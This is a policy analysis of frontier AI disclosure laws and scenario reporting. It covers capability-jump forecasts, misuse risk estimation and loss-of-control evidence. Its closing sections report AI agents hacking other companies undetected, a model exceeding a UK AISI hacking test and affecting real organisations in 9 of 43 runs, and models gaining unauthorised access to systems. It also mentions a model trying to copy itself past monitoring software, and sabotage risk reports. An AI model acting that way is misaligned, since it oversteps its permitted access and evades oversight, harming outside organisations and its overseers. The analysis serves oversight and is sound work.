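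The Code also requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and to explain the assumptions behind the estimate. The signatory must outline the safeguards that each risk level would require.

Developers send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. California's release reports go to the public, a difference that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted when SB 53 became law. The Code asks companies to publish summaries only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether each company's scenarios are demanding or just few and mild.

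OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code is voluntary, but Meta must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could start fining companies for breaking them on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

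| | Status in December 2026 | What the public sees | What the regulator receives | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Frameworks and release reports, with redactions | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The same documents as in California | Registrations; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
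| EU AI Act and Code | In force | Summaries, where needed | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### What the current duties leave out

A framework is already partly a plan for models that don't exist yet, because it describes what the company will do if a model crosses a threshold. Under the EU's Code, the company also estimates when a model will cross it. But a company can do both without checking whether it could carry out the plan if the estimate were wrong.

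Suppose a developer expects a model to cross its next threshold in twelve months. The developer has promised in its framework to have stronger security for such a model, and the work will take nine months. If the forecast is right, the security will be ready three months early. If the model instead crosses the threshold after four months, the security will be five months late, and the company will have to choose between leaving its best model unused until then and running it with weaker protection than it promised. In a scenario report, the company would have to state which it would choose and who has the authority to decide.

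The climate reporting standard IFRS S2 requires companies to disclose what money and assets they could redirect in response to climate risks. AI developers have no equivalent duty to disclose how much computing power they could move to safety work in an emergency or how long they could delay a release.

The current reporting duties also focus on risks from each developer's own models, so a developer has less reason to analyse what it would do if a competitor released a dangerous model first or if thieves published a rival's weights. Some frameworks mention such cases, but mainly to preserve the developer's freedom to respond.

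### What the published frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the quality of these frameworks. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. A framework scores 10% if it barely acknowledges the subject of a criterion, 25% if it covers the subject partially, and 50% if it covers it moderately well.

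The median developer scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so developers could improve a great deal by using methods that a competitor already uses.

Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. One of Meta's scenarios describes an attack on a fully patched corporate network in which AI automates every stage, from breaking in to stealing data or demanding a ransom, at much lower cost than hiring criminals. Meta also names the capability that would make the attack possible. xAI listed five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI's help. Both give testers something specific to look for. No developer estimated how likely or severe such scenarios would be.

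These published scenarios deal with misuse. Measures against loss of control were much weaker, with a median score of 6%. Developers typically described research they hoped to do, and almost all developers scored zero on identifying previously unknown kinds of risk.

Many commitments left the final decision open. Companies wrote that they "may" take an important step or would take it "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who could veto a release. OpenAI and Anthropic both included clauses that let them set their safeguards partly by what competitors did. Anthropic's clause allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. One argument for this is that a company's restraint achieves less when the danger already exists elsewhere. But outsiders would want to know in advance how far the safeguards could fall,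 and the company would have to tell them if it were required to disclose its analysis of a scenario with a careless competitor.

Even a precise threshold can leave out the hardest part, which is what a company does before it can confirm that a model has crossed it. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is crossed when the company achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If a generation took ten months in 2024, it would now take two, and four months at that pace would produce two new generations before the company could be sure it had crossed the threshold. A scenario analysis would have to cover what the company does during those four months.

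Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard and checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that companies do 18% of what they should. A company would score badly if its excellent practices were unpublished, and well if it made detailed promises but ignored them. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Other assessments produce different rankings. This one puts Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but the watchdog AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

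The study also predates most of SB 53's first year. It scores the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The results are best read as a baseline for what companies wrote before the law applied to them.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Before SB 53 took effect, there were signs that companies don't always follow the safety policies they publish. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI published its safety policy in August 2025 and then broke it by releasing a coding model. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version.

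There has been little evidence since then. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this and told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The allegation doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law, but it shows a benefit of publication, because outsiders could compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. They can't do this with the confidential summaries.

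A company can also comply with SB 53 by changing its commitments, as long as it publishes and justifies the changes. Readers can then see what changed, but they still have to judge whether the justification is sound. KQED cites a 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they approached certain danger levels.

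Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 is too weak because it provides "disclosure of intent" where the public needs demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence while AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which detailed rules would work. On that view, early weaknesses are useful if the state learns from them.

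In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to consider whether independent verifiers should check companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and whether more loss-of-control events should count as reportable incidents. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The resulting recommendations are not yet law.

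Newsom had also just signed two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), one creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers and the other creates a register of auditors that starts in 2029. For now, California mostly depends on companies to describe their own safety work accurately.

### What a regulator could do with a scenario report

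A scenario report would be more valuable than another framework only if someone in government could use it. Regulators could use one in at least four ways, each requiring different skills and powers.

The easiest use for scenario reports is emergency planning. If a developer's worst misuse scenario involved an attack on water systems, officials could find out which utilities were exposed and agree in advance how the developer would warn them. California's OES is well suited to this work because it already coordinates disaster response, and its cybersecurity centre helps local governments protect their networks. But officials at a water utility can't prepare for a scenario they aren't allowed to see. SB 53 lets OES share incident reports with others in government, but the committee's list of the law's provisions includes no similar permission for the summaries on internal use. A scenario report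 would need clearer rules on sharing. For sharing between states, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

Scenario analyses can also help governments decide what to test, since their testers have limited time with a model before its release. If a company's scenario depends on its monitoring software catching a model that tries to copy itself, testers can concentrate on that software. SB 53 doesn't give OES a testing role, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has one. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, it had agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These agreements are voluntary, as is the framework for early government access set up by a White House executive order in June 2026, so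 a company could leave if the tests became too awkward. The EU's position is stronger because the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself.

If one company reported that it could withdraw a model from all its customers within an hour and another needed three days, a regulator would have good reason to question the second. Current filings rarely allow such comparisons because each company sets its own thresholds, uses its own terms and, for California's summaries, can propose its own timetable. More filings would not fix this unless the regulator asked every developer at least some of the same questions, as the Bank of England did in its climate exercise.

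Finally, a regulator could order a company to correct a weak plan, as US bank regulators did with Wells Fargo's living will. In California, the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public, but SB 53 gives no one the power to reject a framework for being inadequate. The EU comes much closer to allowing such orders, because the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

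The US federal government can also act forcefully without a disclosure law. On 12 June 2026, it used an export control directive to block people who aren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. An official making such a decision would benefit from knowing what the developer expected to happen if access continued or suddenly stopped. CAISI's voluntary agreements are for testing models and are no substitute for a duty to provide that analysis.

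Staffing may limit all four uses more than legal powers do. New York's new AI office announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, little more than three months before its law was due to take effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general added a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Both offices will need people who know enough about frontier models to challenge a report, and most such people work for the developers or could earn far more there than in a state office.

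## Reporting on a sudden jump in AI capability

A developer that has promised stronger safeguards for a more capable model needs to know roughly when that model will arrive. It can estimate the date from how capable its models are now, how fast they are improving, and the capability level at which the new safeguards must be in place. It then checks whether it can have the safeguards ready by then. In a capability jump scenario, the developer repeats this calculation with a faster rate of improvement and works out what it would do if the safeguards came too late.

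### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has a widely cited measure of capability called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February. The horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

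According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

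A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at many tasks that take a person two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because a computer can check the answers and a newcomer can do them without knowing a company's history.

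Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. These values are less certain than the early ones. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the newest models failed few of the tasks in its test, and from May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long most of them would take a person.

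### A worked example

Suppose a developer's best model has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. The company has decided that a model with a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, needs much stronger protection against theft and misuse. Preparing that protection takes nine months. The horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. In general:

months to the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

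| Horizon doubles every | Months to the threshold | Safeguards that take nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13.3 | Ready 4.3 months early |
| 3.6 months | 12.0 | Ready 3 months early |
| 2.7 months | 9.0 | Ready just in time |
| 2 months | 6.6 | 2.4 months late |

The company can calculate the 2.7-month figure by dividing nine months by 3.3 doublings, without predicting anything. It may be the most useful number in the filing, because anyone with a new measurement of the growth rate can use it to tell at once whether the plan still works.

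An error in the starting value can matter as much as an error in the rate. If the model's true horizon is 40 hours, it is only two doublings from the threshold. Even at the slower rate, it would reach the threshold in eight months, a month before the safeguards are ready. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to this range.

AI tools that speed up research might also shorten the preparation time by speeding up work on safeguards. If they cut it from nine months to six, the company would be ready even in the fast case, with less than three weeks to spare. But the tools would do little to speed up the hiring of security staff or the delivery of new hardware.

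### What a filing should state

For a reader to repeat and challenge the calculation, a developer would have to disclose:

- the measure it uses, the latest value and the margin of error, including for models that only its own staff use;
- the growth rate it expects, the data behind that rate, and the result at a much faster one;
- the threshold, and what a model at that level could do that calls for stronger safeguards;
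- how long each safeguard takes to prepare, when work on it began, and the growth rate at which it would be late;
- what the company would do if the threshold came first, such as locking the model away or limiting it to a few staff;
- how the forecast in its last filing compared with what happened.

Leaving out internal models could hide part of the growth. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

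### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on how fast one developer's models are improving. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

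If the invented developer's rate of improvement doubled, its doubling time would fall from four months to two, provided that time horizons speed up as much as benchmark scores do. With a speedup in METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the developer would reach the threshold in about four and a half to ten months. The safeguards would be late if the speedup were above about 1.5 times, so a company in this position couldn't rule out either being ready in time or being late.

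Readers can't check METR's central conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A scenario report would need to cover that division, since it affects how quickly a company can prepare safeguards.

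METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access in future by criticising redactions.

The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

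The public wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but it did not show readers how close the company was to its threshold. METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A filing that gave the number and its range would have let readers see that the models might already have crossed it.

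On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement came in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met when the company either observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic attributed its decision to expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had already written that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

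Acting on expectations is sensible because safeguards take time to prepare. But outsiders can assess such a decision only if the company publishes the forecast behind it, including a date and a rate.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has released more figures about its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

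| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single average would hide this difference, which matters for a scenario because the hardest steps may slow the rest.

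OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone. If researchers learned to hand over only suitable tasks, the success rate would rise even with the same model. If they started assigning harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement. The company could reduce this problem by giving each new model the same set of past tasks.

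### Disputed growth rates

Recent measurements of AI progress give very different speed-ups, partly because they measure different things.

| What researchers measured | Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | Since October 2025 against the period before | 1.9 times |
| The same index, all developers' models | The same periods | 1.4 times |
| Researchers' progress on one coding task | Using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times |
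| How well OpenAI's models predict its own code | Since early 2026 against 2022–2025 | About 7 times |

The first two figures come from METR's assessment, and the first ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers using the newer Anthropic model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older one. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the last measure in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It describes how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be a useful assistant, so a sevenfold change in it does not necessarily mean a sevenfold change in what models can do.

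The time-horizon data also have problems. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that models advanced far more easily from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in the time humans need. A growth rate that includes progress on the shorter tasks could therefore be too high for longer ones. Above 30 minutes, however, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, which gives some support to extrapolating from recent, longer tasks.

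There is a larger dispute about how well models do ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal's summary, the length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's measure were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) finds that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them good enough to use.

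These results are evidence against using a time horizon alone to predict when AI will automate research, because research requires a good deal of judgement. They matter less for some kinds of misuse, such as breaking into computers. A hacking program either works or doesn't, so progress on checkable tasks is a better guide to that danger than to research automation. A developer would therefore need to choose a suitable measure for each threshold.

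Disagreement about the rate is also a reason to analyse several rates. A regulator can see that a plan fails at anything below 2.7 months without deciding whether two months or four is correct.

### Whether publication would help rivals

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is serious when the evidence reveals which training methods work or where the bottlenecks are, because a rival could save months by learning which experiments to skip.

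The objection is weaker for growth rates, dates and preparation times. OpenAI has published its agents' success rates and costs, along with its models' scores at predicting text, and has proposed that other labs publish similar indicators, so it presumably considers the risk acceptable. Publishing even a growth rate alone could do some harm, since a company that learns its competitor is moving twice as fast may cut its own safety work to catch up.

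Anthropic's August report suggests a compromise, because the company gave an outside evaluator a fuller and less certain account than it gave the public. A developer could likewise file the sensitive evidence confidentially and publish the result with its range. It would also need to state publicly whether the published conclusions depended on the withheld evidence, as METR did.

### Choosing figures to get a convenient answer

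A developer can change the date substantially without inventing data. Suppose the company in the example keeps its 160-hour threshold but switches from METR's tasks to its own employees' work at 80% reliability, where the same model's horizon is 16 minutes. The horizon would then have to grow 600-fold, which takes just over nine doublings. At four months per doubling, the company would reach the threshold in three years instead of 13 months.

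Staff surveys can also be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The problems included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A company that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard benefits from forecasting slow progress, while one that wants to impress investors benefits from forecasting fast progress. Requiring companies to give the same forecast in both settings would make either distortion harder to maintain. A regulator should also require a company that changes its measure to keep publishing results under the old one for at least another year.

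### Scoring the forecasts

Armour and colleagues doubted that anyone could judge climate risk assessors by their accuracy, because the results might take decades to come in. AI forecasts can be checked much sooner. In March 2025, someone who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes and assumed the long-run doubling time of seven months would have predicted a horizon of about 6 hours and 40 minutes for November 2026. A four-month doubling time would have given about 32 hours. The reported horizon was about 40 hours, or one working week, which is six times the first forecast and fairly close to the second.

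METR changed its tasks between the measurements, and the latest estimate is uncertain. But even if the true horizon were only 20 hours, the forecast based on a seven-month doubling time would be too low by a factor of three. A developer that had planned its safeguards around that trend would have learned of the error in less than two years.

Other forecasts are harder to score. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is far above that, but the bottom of its range is 1.3. Mowshowitz also thinks METR's findings put progress several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025. Naam, however, calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than 100 times. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz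 is looking at the speed of research and Naam at the length of tasks.

Developers can be held to their forecasts only if each filing specifies in advance the measure, the set of tasks, the success rate and the date. Each filing should also name a substitute in case the measure stops working, as METR's time-horizon measure did above 16 hours.

A regulator overseeing a handful of developers would have few forecasts to score each year, and a general acceleration in AI progress could make all of them wrong at once. One miss would therefore prove little about a company's honesty, but repeated misses in the direction that saved the company money would justify closer inspection.

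Scoring would also show when a company's scenario had been too mild. If capability grew faster than the fastest rate the company had analysed, the regulator could require a harsher scenario in the next filing. Alyeska's plan assumed calm weather, and no one challenged it until a tanker ran aground.

A company could also miss its forecast by acting responsibly. For example, it might predict that a model will cross the threshold in seven months, then postpone training until the safeguards are ready. Companies should therefore state the training schedule behind each forecast, so that a regulator can tell a deliberate delay from a bad prediction.

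## Reporting on misuse and loss of control

A capability forecast estimates when a more dangerous model might arrive, but not how much harm people could do with it or what would happen if it acted against its operators' intentions. Analysts can split misuse into steps and estimate each one, because attackers are people and researchers can measure how much AI helps people. Severe loss of control has no past cases to study, so analysts have much less evidence about it, and developers mostly report on it by arguing that it is unlikely.

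### Splitting misuse into steps

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation estimate the risk of accidents with few or no precedents by mapping what could follow from a failure, such as a burst pipe, and by working back from an accident to its possible causes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers do the same. A developer would describe step by step how a model could contribute to a harm, and experts would help estimate how likely and how severe each step is.

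For a deliberate attack, a simple model needs five estimates:

- how many people want to cause the harm and have the basic means to try;
- what share of them try in a given year;
- how often an attempt succeeds without AI;
- how much AI changes that chance;
- how much harm a successful attack does.

Suppose 1,000 people are willing to carry out an attack, 1% of them try each year, and 0.1% of attempts succeed. That makes ten attempts and 0.01 successes a year, or one success every 100 years on average. If an AI model raises the chance of success by 40%, there would be 0.014 successes a year, or one every 71 years. If each successful attack kills 10,000 people, the average toll rises from 100 deaths a year to 140, and the model accounts for 40 of them, although in nearly every year there would be no deaths at all.

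Nobody knows any of these inputs well. A tenfold range for each of the first three would give a thousandfold range for the answer.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People willing | 320 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Share who try each year | 0.32% | 1% | 3.2% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.032% | 0.1% | 0.32% |
| Average time between successes | 3,000 years | 100 years | 3 years |

Adding a tenfold range for the size of the harm would widen the combined range from a thousandfold to ten thousandfold. If an analyst's estimate of each factor could be ten times too high or ten times too low, the range is a hundredfold for each factor and a millionfold for the first three together.

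These are extreme cases, in which every estimate is wrong in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel. If each tenfold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is only about 54-fold. But the errors may not be independent, because an analyst who overestimates how many people are willing may well overestimate how many of them try.

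A filing that reported only 0.014 attacks a year would therefore look far more precise than it was. The percentage increase due to AI is a better figure to publish, because a 40% increase doesn't depend on whether the starting figure is 0.0003 or 0.3. The relative effect of safeguards doesn't depend on the number of attackers either. If filters stop 90% of attackers from getting the model's help, the model adds 0.0004 successes a year instead of 0.004, a tenfold reduction. A government deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable would still need some idea of the total.

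More people could also try the attack if AI makes it look easier. If the share who try doubles to 2% and the chance of success rises by 40%, the expected number of successes rises to 0.028 a year, nearly three times the original figure. An experiment that measured only the chance of success would miss most of that increase.

### From estimates to limits

Campos and colleagues would use such models to decide what safeguards a developer needs. Someone first sets a risk tolerance, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an attacker to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then judge which test results would mean that a model could push the risk above that level, and how well the safeguards would have to work to keep it below. In a survey, for example, they might say which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware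 into a large US company by ten percentage points. A developer whose safeguards fell short would have to stop development until they improved.

This would connect a test score to a harm the public cares about. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Airlines fly so many hours that investigators can eventually tell whether the industry meets this standard. An annual limit on AI-assisted attacks would be harder to check. If the true risk were 20% a year, twice the limit in the example, there would still be about an even chance of three years without an attack.

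The paper is a proposal and doesn't show that experts would estimate these risks accurately. When it came out in February 2025, no developer had set an explicit tolerance of this kind.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly measured one of the five quantities, the change that AI makes to the chance of success. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all internet access. They randomly assigned 77 to also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to work without AI models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

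Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. But with only nine completions, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the probability of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

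The researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks for more precision, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. But other results also suggest that AI helped modestly. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

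The models were less useful for analysing genetic sequences, where they often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Risk models often depend on expert opinion, and these shifts are a reason to be careful with opinions from people who haven't tried the task with the tools.

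Applying the pooled range to the invented attack gives between 0.0074 and 0.026 successes a year. That is a 3.5-fold range for AI's effect, much narrower than the tenfold ranges assumed for the other factors. The trial can't narrow those other ranges, because it didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much harm they would do. A real attack could also be harder than the trial, because the attacker might have to build a laboratory, or easier, because the attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks.

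The trial's age matters more, because its models were already half a year old when the results came out and developers have since released much stronger ones. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which compare people working with and without AI. His statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives no figures. A duty to publish scenario reports could require the company to name the models it tested, describe the comparison group and give the range of results. The company could also state in advance how large an effect would make it tighten its safeguards.

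Amodei added that Anthropic had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Outsiders have very little evidence on how many people try this, and a count of such attempts would provide some. The count would miss attackers who used another company's model or escaped detection, and it would include people who were only curious. But if every developer counted attempts in the same way, a regulator could at least see whether attempts were becoming more common.

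### What a misuse report should withhold

Readers need detail to check a misuse scenario, but too much detail would help an attacker. Hong and colleagues show how much researchers can safely publish. They named the five tasks, gave the success rate for each and described in general terms where the models helped. A scenario report could give the same level of detail. It should not reveal which requests get past the company's filters, or what advice would help an attacker complete the hardest step.

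*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests deciding separately who may see each kind of information. Governments would receive everything, including details of planned training runs. Independent experts, and other developers that file their own reports, would receive information on risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards. Every recipient would have to be able to keep the information confidential. Government bodies would also need independence, the technical skill to understand the reports, and the authority to act on them. No single agency would need to receive everything, because a biosecurity agency may be better placed than a general AI office to handle a biological scenario.

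Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a training method that makes a model safer may also be a trade secret. Companies withhold information from both attackers and rivals, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's November assessment. A filing should state the reason for each omission, because readers may accept withholding information that would help attackers but object if the omission only protects a company's lead.

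Some information is dangerous only for a time. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biology classifiers that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. Announcing the gap while it was open could have led attackers to exploit it. Once a company has closed such a gap, disclosing it is much less risky and lets readers correct their estimates of risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, explains that Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk after finding the gap.

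Suppose a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests when it works but fails completely for eleven months of the year. Over the whole year, it stops only 7.5% of them. A misuse scenario should therefore include the possibility that a safeguard fails without anyone noticing, and state how soon the company would find out.

### Why loss of control has no base rate

Analysts estimating misuse can start from what people have done in the past. Only smaller incidents of loss of control have occurred, and the rates analysts calculate from them depend almost entirely on which cases they count.

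Anthropic has published two sets of figures that illustrate this. The first comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

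The other set comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company searched about 481 million records of its models at work, mostly from tests and training, and found four incidents, or about one per 120 million records, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to someone else's computer systems. The low rate partly reflects a lack of opportunity, because a model without internet access can't break into an outside company's systems.

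The AISI rate applies to one model, on one hacking task, without safeguards. The lower rate includes many records in which nothing could have gone wrong. Neither figure is the probability of a severe loss of control. A developer could quote either one accurately, and readers would get a very different impression of the danger depending on which it chose.

### Arguments in place of numbers

Developers' risk reports instead list ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe and argue that each is unlikely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating to "low".

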